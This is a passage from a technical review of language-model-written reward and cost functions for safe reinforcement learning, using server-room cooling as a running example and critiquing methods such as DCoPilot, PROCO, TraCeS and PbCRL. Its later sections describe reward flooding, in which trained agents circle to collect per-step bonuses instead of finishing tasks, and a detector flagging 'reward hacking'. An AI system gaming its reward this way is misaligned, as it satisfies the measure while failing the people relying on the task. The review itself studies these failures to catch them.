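The team ran repeated searches only for family (a), with five random seeds for the language model. With corner results, the violation cost of the best candidate dropped to nearly zero within the first few rounds and stayed there. Without them, it fluctuated between rounds, and some rounds produced rewards that did not express the limits adequately. The energy scores were similar with and without corner results. The steadier violation cost is the best evidence that corner results make the search more reliable, but five seeds on one task is a small sample for such a variable process. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls found that the average candidate fails and that finding a good one takes several runs.

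*DCoPilot*'s search was also small, with 25 candidates against 80 in *Eureka*'s original configuration of five rounds of 16. *MLREF* (2026) reused that configuration when it compared reward-design methods with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *DCoPilot* may have generated fewer than 25, because the team counted only ten requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, with replies about long enough for one function each. A larger search or a current model might find a good reward form without any corner results, but it might also make better use of them, so their benefit could be smaller or larger.

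The main gap is that the experiment removed the corner results without replacing them with results from the same number of runs elsewhere in the operating range. Corner results give the language model measurements from four extreme settings, so the improvement could come from the extremes, from having several settings, or from having any measurements at all. The same trajectories also determine which candidates survive, so better selection could account for some of the benefit even if the figures in the prompt did not affect the language model's output.

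Three further searches, each with the same number of training runs, would help to separate these explanations:

| What replaces the usual corner feedback | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Results from four settings well inside the range | Whether the settings have to be extreme |
| Results from four runs at the same middle setting | Whether the settings have to differ |
| Corner results used to select candidates but left out of the prompt | Whether the language model learns from the results |

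If four interior settings worked as well as the corners, engineers could use whatever trajectories they already had. The difference between interior and corner settings is also relevant to loops that provide other kinds of feedback, such as the diagnosis of a failed grid-world run in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*.

All the trajectories came from simulators, which is a greater limitation at the extremes of the operating range than elsewhere. Each simulated fan, chiller and server room is a neural network trained on operating data. The team creates a heavier load by modifying the configuration of the current room. If the real room has never held that many servers, the simulator has no data from such conditions, so its predictions may be least accurate where *DCoPilot* tests its rewards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulated airflow, heat transfer and equipment delays differ from real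 ones, and that sensor noise could degrade the controllers. They did not test in a working data centre, whereas Zhan and colleagues did so for 2,000 hours with their hand-written reward.

### When the corners are enough

Corner tests find the worst case if the violation cost changes in only one direction as each parameter increases. From any setting in the range, an engineer could move the number of servers to its minimum or maximum, whichever does not reduce the cost, and then do the same with the temperature limit. This leads to a corner where the cost is at least as high as at the starting point, so no setting in the range can be worse than the worst corner.

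Some physical systems have a related property. A system is *monotone* if raising its starting state never lowers any later state. Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems*, define this with a function f that gives the next state from the current state x and an input v:

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, v) \le f(x', v)$$

A server room with fixed cooling roughly fits this definition, since a room that starts warmer stays warmer. If more servers also mean a higher temperature at the next step, then for a fixed action the next state lies between the results of two extreme cases, the coolest start with the fewest servers and the warmest start with the most. *Robust Model Predictive Control Exploiting Monotonicity Properties* (2024) shows that these two cases give the tightest possible range.

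This property can greatly reduce the number of tests. Methods that query a simulator throughout the range often need exponentially more samples as the number of state variables grows. Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues instead proved safety for models of population growth and road traffic from a few recorded trajectories, which did not have to be safe.

The type of limit also matters. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves that a monotone system is safe exactly when a certain kind of monotone certificate exists, provided that every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe. The unsafe range "above 27 °C" meets this condition, but "outside 18 to 27 °C" does not, because 17 °C is unsafe and 20 °C is safe. An engineer can split the band into an upper and a lower limit and check the two from opposite extremes of the operating range.

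A controller that reacts to temperature can destroy the ordering even when the room itself is monotone. In a simple model, the servers add h degrees per step and the controller removes c(T) degrees:

$$T_{\text{next}} = T + h - c(T)$$

A warmer start leads to a warmer next step as long as the controller removes at most one extra degree for each extra degree in the room. If it reacts more strongly, the order can reverse, and the hottest start is then no longer the worst case. For example, with h equal to 2, a controller that removes 1 degree at 25 °C and 4 degrees at 26 °C takes a room at 25 °C up to 26 °C and a room at 26 °C down to 24 °C.

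Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the controllers that generated their data raise their action as the state rises. If the action is the temperature of the supplied air, such a controller blows warmer air into a warmer room, which is the opposite of what cooling requires. *DCoPilot* also trains a different controller at each corner, so even if the room were perfectly monotone, good results from those four controllers would not prove anything about a fifth one trained at a setting between them.

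### Failures between the corners

The team measured some failures that were worse inside the range than at its ends. In family (a), they tested each method at 11 agreed temperatures from 22 to 27 °C and at 11 server counts from 100 to 150. When the language model chose the actions directly, the average temperature error was 0.1 °C at 22 °C and 0.2 °C at 27 °C, but 0.4 to 0.6 °C at every half-degree setting in between. This method retrieves examples from past operation, so the database presumably contained only whole-degree settings. Testing only the two ends would have missed these larger errors.

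The error follows a similar pattern as the number of servers changes. EvoReward's average error was 0.2 °C with 100 servers and 1.8 °C with 150, but it reached 2.7 °C with 145. Corner tests would have revealed the problem but underestimated the error by a third.

*DCoPilot* itself had an error of only 0.1 to 0.2 °C at all of these settings. The paper's text lists its averages as 0.43 and 0.38 °C, but those figures belong to the conventional control code, for which the text also lists them. So for this one family, a reward form chosen at the corners of the operating range also worked well inside it. It helped that the hypernetwork learned from controllers trained throughout the range.

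Generated code can also contain a mistake that doesn't show at the corners. Suppose a reward form multiplies its temperature penalty by (ψ − 24.5)², perhaps in a misguided attempt to adjust for different limits. The multiplier is 6.25 at 22 and 27 °C, so the controllers at all four corners are trained with a strong temperature penalty. At 24.5 °C the multiplier is zero, so the controller has no incentive to hold the temperature.

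Equipment can cause the same kind of failure. If a second cooling unit starts only when a room's load passes a threshold, the room runs steadily on one unit when the load is well below the threshold and on two when it is well above. Near the threshold, the second unit may keep switching on and off and make the temperature swing.

Experiments that test only low and high values assume that the response is close to linear between the two, as SAS's *Example 7.3 Factorial Design with Center Points* explains. A standard check for curvature is to add runs at the centre. For *DCoPilot*, one centre point would be 125 servers at 24.5 °C. Adding it would mean five training runs per candidate instead of four and would catch the multiplier mistake immediately. It could still miss a narrow failure elsewhere, such as the half-degree errors, which also occurred at settings like 22.5 and 26.5 °C. A few random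 settings, different in each round, would make a reward less likely to pass merely because it suits a fixed set of tests.

### More conditions, many more corners

An operating range with k parameters has 2^k corners. Heat load and one temperature setting give 4 corners. Adding an independent humidity limit gives 8, and ten parameters give 1,024.

*DCoPilot*'s formula has one ψ_min and one ψ_max, even when ψ contains several SLA bounds. Read literally, it would combine the lowest temperature limit with the lowest humidity limit, and the highest with the highest, but never a low temperature limit with a high humidity limit. This keeps the number of corners at four but could leave out the hardest combination.

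With two parameters, testing rewards at the corners takes little computing time. The whole offline process for family (a) took 37 minutes on one server when the team trained the hypernetwork on eight specifications. Testing the four corners took 14 of those minutes, or about 3.6 minutes per corner. At the same rate, six parameters (64 corners) would take almost four hours, and ten (1,024 corners) would take about two and a half days. More hardware would shorten this, since the training runs are independent.

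The number of corners stays the same when engineers only want finer coverage inside the range. Going from 8 to 32 specifications increased the total time from 37 to 96 minutes, but the reward search only took 23 minutes instead of 21 because it used the same four corners. Nearly all the extra time went into recording trajectories, which took 9.5 times as long. The team attributes this increase to running the specifications one after another, though that alone would explain only a fourfold increase.

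Engineers with many parameters can reduce the number of tests by adapting the method in *DrEureka*. Ma and colleagues vary one physical property of the simulated robot at a time, find the range in which the controller still works, and give these ranges to the language model. Testing both ends of ten parameters one at a time takes 20 runs, instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination. However, it misses failures that occur only when two parameters are at their extremes together. A cooling plant may cope with 150 servers at 27 °C and with 100 servers at 22 °C, yet fail with 150 servers at 22 °C.

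A compromise is to choose a few corners so that every pair of extremes occurs together at least once. For ten parameters, six well-chosen corners are enough. Failures that occur only when three extremes coincide can still be missed, so engineers should add any larger combination they already know is dangerous, such as a full room on a hot day with one cooling unit out of service.

The requirements may be impossible to meet at some corners. If the cooling plant cannot hold 150 servers at 22 °C even at full power, every candidate will have large violations there. Averaging over the corners can then hide the differences between candidates, and the language model may keep increasing the temperature penalty, which wastes energy at the other settings. Running the plant at full cooling at each corner before the search begins would identify these cases. A better reward function cannot fix them, but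 the operator can reduce the permitted load or renegotiate the limit.

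## Using labelled safe and unsafe examples to test or learn a cost function

Engineers can find many mistakes in a cost function before training a controller on it by running the function on recorded states that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Runs at extreme settings reveal problems in a reward only after someone has trained controllers on it.

Labelled examples can go into the prompt as feedback, like *DCoPilot*'s summaries of its corner runs. They can also form a test that generated code must pass, or train a neural network that replaces the code, as in TTCT. A handful of examples can expose a mistake in a ten-line function, but a network usually needs thousands because it has little else to learn from. An example that has been in the prompt is a weaker test afterwards, because the language model can fit its code to it.

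### PROCO: checking the code before training

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* describes PROCO, a method for learning from records with few or no accidents. PROCO gives a language model the written safety limit and a description of what the controller observes, and the model writes the cautious cost function mentioned earlier, which also flags near-violations.

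A program checks this function in two ways. The function must flag all of up to 100 unsafe transitions (recorded steps from one state to the next). It must also flag between 10 and 30 percent of the safe data, so that it is conservative without flagging everything. If it fails, the program sends the percentage to the language model and requests another version, up to ten times. If no version passes, PROCO trains with the one that came closest.

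In one task, a robot pushes a box and must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The first cost function flagged states within 0.3 metres of a hazard or 0.45 metres of a pillar, which made up only 2 percent of the safe data. The model increased the distances to 0.6 and 0.75 metres, and the share rose to 40 percent. It then settled on 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

Another task shows why such a test can find problems that a code review would miss. A walking robot must not exceed a speed of 2.3415. The first cost function flagged anything within 5 percent of that limit but caught only 98 of the 100 unsafe examples. The code matched the written rule, but the robot observes only its speed at the end of each step, which can differ from its speed during the step. A margin of 10 percent caught 99, and the model then raised the margin to 15 percent. A server room controller would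 have the same problem if it received five-minute averages while the limit in the contract applied to every peak.

### States that are safe but doomed

A state can be within the safety limit even when the controller can no longer prevent a violation. If a person stops a robot just before it hits a wall, every recorded state is within the limit, including the last one, from which the robot would have crashed. A controller trained on this recording will not learn from it to avoid that last state.

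PROCO identifies such states with the value

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{t}\, h(s_t)$$

where h is positive for an unsafe state and zero or negative for a safe one. The maximum picks out the worst moment of a run that starts in state s, and the minimum takes the controller for which that moment is least bad. If the result is positive, no controller can avoid a violation.

PROCO trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, because the recordings do not show what other actions would have led to. Starting from recorded states, it tries slightly varied actions and keeps the predicted runs in which the cost function flags a state as unsafe.

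A cautious cost function helps because prediction errors accumulate. Suppose a cooling unit has failed, and a room at 26 °C warms by 0.3 °C per step whatever the controller does. The networks must predict four steps ahead to see it pass 27 °C, but only two if the function flags anything above 26.5 °C. The paper gives a lower bound on the danger value Q that the method learns for a doomed state:

$$Q(s,a) \ \ge\ (1-\gamma^{t})\,h_{\min} + \gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}[h(s_t)] - \gamma^{t}\,t\,K\delta$$

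Here t is the number of steps until the violation, δ is the prediction error per step, and K limits how much that error can change the expected value of h. The method is guaranteed to recognise the state only if the right-hand side is positive. If h is −1 for safe states and 1 for unsafe ones, γ is 0.99 and Kδ is 0.3, the bound is 0.37 for a violation that is certain to occur in two steps and −0.23 for one that is certain to occur in four. Whether recognition is guaranteed therefore depends on the margin.

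The theorems assume that every doomed state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps. The first theorem also assumes that the true next state is always among the networks' predictions, which rarely holds in practice. The bound above instead assumes a limit on the average prediction error. It also assumes that similar distributions of states have similar expected violations, which is automatically true when h has only two values. But all the theorems take the cost function as given, so if the language model misread the written safety limit, they apply to the wrong limit.

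### What the checks contributed

The team added PROCO to three existing methods for learning from recorded data and tested them on 17 simulated robot tasks. The training data contained no unsafe steps, but the team kept 100 unsafe examples per task for checking the code. It counts any reported cost up to 1, which corresponds to ten violations per episode, as safe, although the stated goal is zero.

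| Existing method | Average cost, without and with PROCO | Tasks counted as safe, without and with | Average reward, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

The paper describes these as safety improvements of more than 400 percent, but its percentages are the absolute drop in cost multiplied by 100. The cost fell by a factor of 5 to 18. The reward also fell by half or more, which means that much of the added safety came from sacrificing task performance.

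According to another theorem, adding PROCO cannot make a method less safe by causing it to underestimate danger, however poor the predictions are. But adding PROCO does not always make behaviour safer. On the walking task, it raised LSPC's cost from 0.00 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83.

The team then removed parts of the FISOR version, which had a cost of 0.60 when complete. With neither check on the code, the average cost was 1.45. Allowing one revision reduced it to 1.35, and allowing five reduced it to 0.90. The cost was 1.51 without the request for caution in the prompt and 1.27 without the predicted runs. Predicting five steps ahead instead of one raised it to 4.41, mostly on tasks where the networks predicted poorly, as the theory would suggest.

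Results on single tasks were erratic, so the averages are more informative. On one task, the cost was 1.19 with no revisions, 2.64 with one, 3.77 with five and 0.04 with ten. The checks are also quick. Ten rounds of revision took at most 12 minutes on one task, compared with nearly two hours to train the controller.

The experiments do not show how well the checks work without unsafe examples. The version without checks dropped both, so the team never tested the safe-data check by itself. That check would have rejected the first box-pushing function, which flagged only 2 percent of the safe data, but it would also accept a function that flagged a random fifth of the data. An operator with no recorded accidents could create unsafe examples by editing safe records, for instance by raising one inlet temperature to 28 °C.

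### An acceptance test for a server room

Suppose the rule is that no server inlet may exceed 27 °C. The operator has 100 unsafe and 1,000 safe snapshots of all the inlet sensors, and uses PROCO's two criteria. Five imaginary candidates might give these results:

| The function flags a snapshot if | Unsafe flagged, of 100 | Safe flagged, of 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average inlet is above 27 °C | 41 | 0 | Fails, misses hot spots |
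| The hottest inlet is above 27 °C | 100 | 0 | Fails, has no margin |
| The hottest inlet is above 26 °C | 100 | 180 | Passes |
| The hottest inlet is above 24 °C | 100 | 720 | Fails, too cautious |
| The hottest inlet is above 27, with readings in Fahrenheit | 100 | 1,000 | Fails, wrong unit |

The second function fails this test but is still the right one for counting violations. A function that counts violations should instead be tested on whether it flags every unsafe snapshot and no safe ones.

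The 10 to 30 percent range also depends on the records. The same 26 °C function might flag 18 percent of a summer log and 1 percent of a winter log. The test set needs snapshots close to the limit. If every unsafe snapshot were above 29 °C, even a function with a threshold of 28 °C would catch them all.

Passing is weaker evidence than "100 out of 100" suggests. A function that misses a fraction p of unsafe states passes 100 independent cases with probability

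$$(1-p)^{100}$$

For p = 0.03 this is 0.048, so about 1 in 20 such functions would pass. A perfect score therefore rules out miss rates above about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 cases without a miss.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 100 snapshots come from two hot afternoons, they may provide little more evidence than two independent cases, and two successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to 78 percent. Retries also weaken the test. If a model writes ten unrelated functions that each miss 3 percent of unsafe states, the chance that at least one passes the test is 39 percent. The operator should therefore use one set of examples for revision and keep another for a single final test.

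Even an accurate miss rate (the share of unsafe states that the cost function fails to penalise) applies only to the states in the log. Training moves a controller towards states that the function does not penalise, so if the code ignores one rack's temperature sensor, the controller may learn to let that rack overheat.

### Learning the limit from accepted and rejected runs

People can sometimes recognise unacceptable behaviour without being able to write down the limit. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. This may be fine at low speed but unacceptable at high speed or in bad weather, so a fixed limit on time outside the lane would be wrong in some conditions.

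TraCeS learns from labels that state only whether a run has stayed acceptable so far. A neural network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that the run has not yet broken the limit. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor:

$$\hat{P}(\text{no violation}) = \prod_t p_t, \qquad c_t = -\ln p_t$$

If four steps have factors of 1, 0.98, 0.5 and 0.99, the probability is their product, 0.49, and the third step accounts for 0.69 of the total cost of 0.72. The network thus learns which steps to assign the cost to, without labels for individual steps.

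Low and colleagues require at least 90 percent of runs to be acceptable. They enforce this by keeping the average total cost below −ln 0.9, or 0.105, which is stricter than necessary. Suppose 95 percent of runs have an estimated probability of 1 of being acceptable, and the rest have a probability of 0.01. The average probability is 95 percent, which meets the requirement, but the average cost is 0.23, which exceeds the limit.

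On eight simulated robot tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25, controllers trained with TraCeS stayed within the limit on average in every task. A standard method that was given the true cost exceeded the limit on three tasks. TraCeS may have done better with less information because its target was stricter.

TraCeS first trained the network on an existing data set, then retrained it on between 2,749 and 5,830 labelled runs per task. Each run had a label every 20 steps, for a total of at least 100,000 labels per task. The simulator supplied the labels in these experiments. A person would need to mark only the first bad checkpoint in each run that broke the limit, because the run stays rejected from then on. In a small additional study, a person labelled 100 runs per repetition according to whether a robot fell, and TraCeS avoided violations more often than two other methods that learn from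 feedback. TraCeS took only about 4 percent more computing time than ordinary safe training.

### Learning the limit from comparisons

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, ask which of two runs is safer, and whether each is safe. Their method, PbCRL, starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. If Ĉ is the learned cost of a run, the probability that a person prefers run 1 is

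$$\Pr(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat{C}_1 - \hat{C}_2}}$$

Comparisons show which run is worse, but little about how much worse. Suppose nine runs have a true cost of 10 and one has a cost of 200. The average is 29, which exceeds a limit of 25. A learned cost function that assigns −1 to each of the nine runs and +1 to the tenth classifies every run correctly against a learned limit of zero. But the average learned cost is −0.8, so the controller appears safe.

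PbCRL pushes the learned cost of unsafe runs above a positive number δ instead of just above zero. The paper proves that this makes high learned costs more likely, but not that it makes the average correct. In the example, raising the tenth run's cost to 2 gives an average of −0.7, which still looks safe. On a navigation task with a limit of 20, the trained controller met the limit only at the two larger values of δ tested: its true cost was 28.1 with δ at 0, 27.5 at 0.1, 18.5 at 1 and 16.5 at 2.

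With δ starting at 1, PbCRL stayed within the limit on average in all six robot tasks, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry version exceeded it in five. Classifying labelled examples accurately does not guarantee a safe controller. On the hardest task, the ordinary version classified runs slightly more accurately than PbCRL, at 82 percent against 80, but its controller had a true cost of 50.8, above the limit of 40, compared with 37.5 for PbCRL.

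Each task used 20,000 queries, 18,000 of them before controller training began. In these experiments, a program answered the queries using the true cost. One person taking 30 seconds per query would need about 167 hours. The early examples also came from a controller trained on the true cost, which an operator who does not know the limit would not have. Without the last 2,000 queries, which were made during training, the controller exceeded the limit on both tasks the team tested.

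| Method | What people label | Labels per task | Computing time | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROCO | Single transitions | Up to 100 unsafe ones, plus a log of safe data | About 2.7 hours | Code |
| TraCeS | Runs, with checkpoints | 2,749 to 5,830 runs, plus initial training data | About 4% more than ordinary safe training | A neural network |
| PbCRL | Pairs of runs | 20,000 queries | About 5 hours | A neural network |

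The methods solve different problems, so their label counts are only roughly comparable. PROCO needs far fewer examples labelled unsafe because someone has already described the limit in words.

### Inferring a written rule from danger warnings

Language models can also turn labelled examples into rules in plain language. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes EPO-Safe, a method in which a language model plans moves in a small grid world and is told which of its steps were dangerous, but not why. After every three attempts, the model reviews the warnings and rewrites its list of rules, which is then added to its next prompt. EPO-Safe does not train a controller or produce a cost function.

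In one grid, pushing a box into a corner causes hidden damage that the visible reward ignores. After one round, the model had identified entering the box's square from the north as dangerous and from the west as safe. By the third round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median of zero warnings in all five grid worlds, and Gemini 3 Flash had the same median in at least four. The paper reports Claude's hidden score in one grid inconsistently: the text gives 41, the value of the safe route, but the table lists a median of 25.

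Gallego also had the model revise its rules using only the visible reward. In a boat-racing grid, Claude started with the best route and ended up going the wrong way round, and its hidden score fell from 20 to −10. The paper concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes behaviour less safe. But the prompt in this version included "No safety warnings" after every attempt, even the dangerous ones, so the experiment compares accurate warnings with false reassurance. This probably exaggerates the effect of leaving warnings out.

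False alarms on half of all safe steps lowered the hidden score by 15 percent on average, less than one might expect, though the drop was 59 percent in one grid. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which are probably more harmful because the model cannot infer a rule about a danger that never triggers a warning.

The largest grid is only seven by eight squares, and five further tests in text form were also simple. Some of the rules apply to only one map, such as a rule to follow a particular sequence of eight moves, which would be useless if the goal moved. A server room has dozens of continuous readings and dangers that develop over hours, so a single warning would have many more possible explanations. An engineer could still use an inferred rule as a first draft of the written requirement, then turn it into code and test the code on new labelled examples.

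## Where model-written rewards break down

A test on labelled examples catches only the mistakes its examples cover, so it helps to know which mistakes language models tend to make. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* contains the most detailed evidence. It studies *shaping* rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote for 13 tasks. Shaping rewards give credit for intermediate steps in a task that otherwise gives a reward only at the end. Nine of the tasks take place in grid worlds, where a program must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The other four use simulated robots.

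For most comparisons, the team repeated the process ten times with newly written code. The table gives the average percentage success rate over the last 100 training episodes, with the standard deviation between repetitions.

| Task | No shaping | Model's first reward | After up to three revisions | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
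| KeyCorridor | 11.7 ± 5.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 | 86.7 ± 28.5 | 29.2 ± 17.8 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 15.8 ± 7.8 | 24.3 ± 10.3 | 18.9 ± 5.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 ± 23.7 | 38.2 ± 19.3 | 54.4 ± 13.7 | 63.1 ± 15.6 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 ± 4.2 | 19.9 ± 6.5 | 23.3 ± 7.2 | 17.7 ± 2.9 |

The team then read the generated code and found two recurring faults, reward flooding and misread interfaces. Rewards too weak to guide the controller were rarer.

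### Small bonuses that outweigh the goal

In *reward flooding*, the reward function gives a small bonus at every step, and the bonuses add up to more than the reward for finishing. One function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so if reaching the goal is worth 1 point, fifty steps forward are worth as much. The trained agent walked in circles and collected a high total, but completed the task in about 5 percent of episodes.

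The paper also prints the code from a milder case. The first version gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps was rewarded as much as opening the door. In a short test run, 29 percent of episodes succeeded. After a warning, the model removed the bonus for holding the key, and success rose to 67 percent. In the next revision it added continuous bonuses for exploring, which it later removed. The final version rewarded each milestone once, and success reached 99 percent.

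Flooding appears in a training log as high reward with little success. The team's detector gives a warning when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20 percent.

A server-room reward could have the same fault. Suppose the code adds 0.1 points for every five-minute step with the fans below half speed. Over a day that comes to 28.8 points, which outweighs a one-off penalty of 20 for overheating. The total reward would rise during training while the minutes above 27 °C did not fall, and an engineer who plotted only the reward would think training was going well.

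### Code that misreads the interface

Language models also get the meaning of variables and action codes wrong. In these grid worlds, action 0 turns the program left and action 2 moves it forward, but some generated functions treated the numbers as compass directions. Others used fields missing from the environment's documentation. In a server room, a similar error would be a reward function that treats a valve command of 0 as closed when it means fully open.

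None of the team's automatic warnings targets this fault. It shows up only indirectly, as low success or as a reward term that stays constant when it should change. Engineers are therefore more likely to spot it if they log each term separately and compare it with a situation they understand, such as a valve they have just opened by hand.

Using undocumented fields or invalid action codes was the easiest fault in the study to prevent. When the prompt listed all seven actions, the layout of the observations and every available field, none of the accepted functions had this fault. Checking for it does not catch a function that rewards action 0 as if it meant "forward", because 0 is a valid code.

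More description in the prompt does not always help. The original prompt also included a field with short texts about events, such as a door opening. In a rerun with five repetitions, success on KeyCorridor was 55.2 percent with this field and 86.8 percent without it. Some of the functions that used the texts had over-specific logic, which may explain the difference. But results on this task vary so much between repetitions that the difference could also be due to chance.

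### Rewards too weak to matter

A bonus can also be so small that training barely responds to it. The team's rule for this case applies only when both the success rate and the average reward are below 0.1. Without the rule, success on DoorKey-8×8 fell from 93 to 64 percent in a small test with three repetitions.

The same log can also come from a controller that only needs more training, since its reward and success rate are low too. In one example, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper trained with its ordinary reward, and its score rose from 453 after 1,000 episodes to 882 after 1,600. Three rounds of reward revision, with the same total number of episodes, reached only 525. Before asking a model for new code, an engineer can train the existing controller for longer and see whether it improves.

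Safety penalties need a different test. If the penalty for overheating is too weak, the controller still earns a high average reward by saving energy. A violation count that stays level throughout training is a sign of this problem. The study did not measure violations because its tasks had no separate safety cost.

### Rewards that do worse than none

LavaGap is the closest of the grid worlds to a safety problem, because the program has to reach a goal while avoiding lava. It succeeded in 64.4 percent of episodes with no shaping, but in only 38.2 percent with the model's first reward. The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although this was not one of the 12 comparisons the team formally tested. Revising the reward raised the average success rate to 54.4 percent, still lower than with no shaping.

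The failed episodes may have ended in lava or run out of time, and the success rate does not separate the two. Bonuses for progress may have lowered the success rate by pulling the program towards the goal along a dangerous route, or by interfering with a task it could learn well enough without help. Results from FourRooms support the second explanation, since that task has no lava and every added reward, including the hand-written one, lowered the average there too.

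Engineers should always train one controller on the original reward for comparison. A server-room controller that already has a proven energy reward and a separate temperature cost may not need reward shaping.

### Good and bad rewards from the same prompt

DoorKey-8×8 had an average score of 58.3 percent with a standard deviation of 47.3. With that average, the largest possible standard deviation is about 50, which would occur if every repetition had scored either 0 or 100 percent. The typical reward therefore worked either nearly always or hardly ever, rather than about 58 percent of the time.

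The team trained controllers on five generated reward functions, using five random seeds for each (a seed fixes the random choices made during training). The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96 percent of the variance in results on DoorKey-8×8, a grid world (uncertainty range 66 to 100 percent), but only 7 percent on Hopper (0 to 63 percent). Retraining with a bad reward function would therefore hardly help in a grid world, but for a physical system like Hopper, a single training run may be a poor guide to the quality of the code.

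Searching through many candidate reward functions does not remove the problem. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls present LEARN-Opt, a loop similar to *Eureka*'s that needs only a description of the system and the goal. They ran it ten times on each of five simulated tasks. Each run had five rounds of eight candidates and produced one winning reward function, which they used to train controllers with four new seeds.

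The average winner did worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks. On a task where a four-legged robot must run forward, the default reward led to a speed of 7.04. LEARN-Opt's average winner reached 5.30, and the best of the ten reached 8.07. For the team's version of *Eureka*, the average was 5.55 and the best was 7.82. These averages exclude the candidates that lost within each search, so a typical candidate was probably worse still. Nearly all the other models the team tried also had averages below the default, so the small model it used was not the only cause.

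Running the whole search several times can help. If 30 percent of searches produced a good reward, five searches would have an 83 percent chance of producing at least one, but the engineer would still have to identify it.

### Feedback that repairs a reward

A language model can often correct a bad reward if it is given feedback on how training went. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tests which information helps by removing parts of that feedback.

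| What the model received after each test run | DoorKey-8×8 success (%) | KeyCorridor success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6 ± 38.9 | 11.5 ± 10.1 |
| The same figures and a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6 ± 30.6 | 70.7 ± 42.9 |
| The same figures and list, plus warnings triggered by the figures | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 86.7 ± 28.5 |

When the model had only figures to work from, its revised rewards were not clearly better than its first attempts. The fixed list made a large difference on KeyCorridor. It included an instruction to avoid bonuses given at every step, but it also included an explanation of the action codes, so some of its benefit may have come from a better description of the interface.

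The data do not establish that the triggered warnings added anything beyond a fixed list of known mistakes. On DoorKey-8×8, the 10-point gap between the two comes almost entirely from one repetition, which scored 1 percent with the fixed list and 100 percent with the warnings. An engineer could get most of the measured benefit by pasting the list into the prompt.

To test whether revision is still useful once the first prompt contains everything the model needs, the team gave three models the complete interface description and the list of mistakes from the start, then compared each model's first reward with its revised one.

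| Model | Task | First reward (%) | Revised reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for testing six at once, but this is weak evidence against revision because the test had little power. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision helped in four of the ten repetitions and made no difference in the other six. When only four repetitions change, the test cannot give a p-value below 0.125, however large the improvements are.

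Other uses of the same effort did about as well as diagnosis. Writing three independent rewards and keeping the best after a short test gave 92.3 percent on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1 percent on KeyCorridor. A small population search tested two candidates, then two revisions of the better one. It averaged higher than diagnosis when both used Haiku and the fuller prompt, though those differences could also be due to chance.

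### False alarms in the diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis can damage a good reward. The flooding detector compares reward with success, but a running task has no point at which the robot succeeds, so the software recorded a success rate of zero in every run. With an average reward of around 2,000 on one running task, the detector reported reward hacking after every round, and the model responded by deleting useful parts of its reward code.

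The team replaced this rule with one that checks whether the reward is rising or falling. The false alarms stopped, but the revised rewards were still no better than the first ones. False alarms probably also occurred on KeyCorridor, where three repetitions without the detector averaged 100 percent success, against 71 percent with it.

Cooling a server room is also a continuous task, with no point at which it succeeds. A loop copied from a grid world would still check for success, and might lead the model to remove a temperature term that works. It would be safer to base the diagnosis on minutes above the temperature limit.

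Even well-chosen averages can hide what the controller does. *RDA* (2026) attributes many of *Eureka*'s misaligned rewards to feedback that contains only coarse reward statistics. The *RDA* method also gives the model images of the behaviour and interprets failures separately for each part of the task. For a server room, a plot of each rack's temperature over a day could similarly show behaviour that the averages hide.

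### When the same model writes the reward and the yardstick

Every repair described so far relies on a measure of success that people supplied. Some systems, such as *E²CFD*, have the language model write that measure as well as the reward. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots, warns that "the two can agree while both misread the task".

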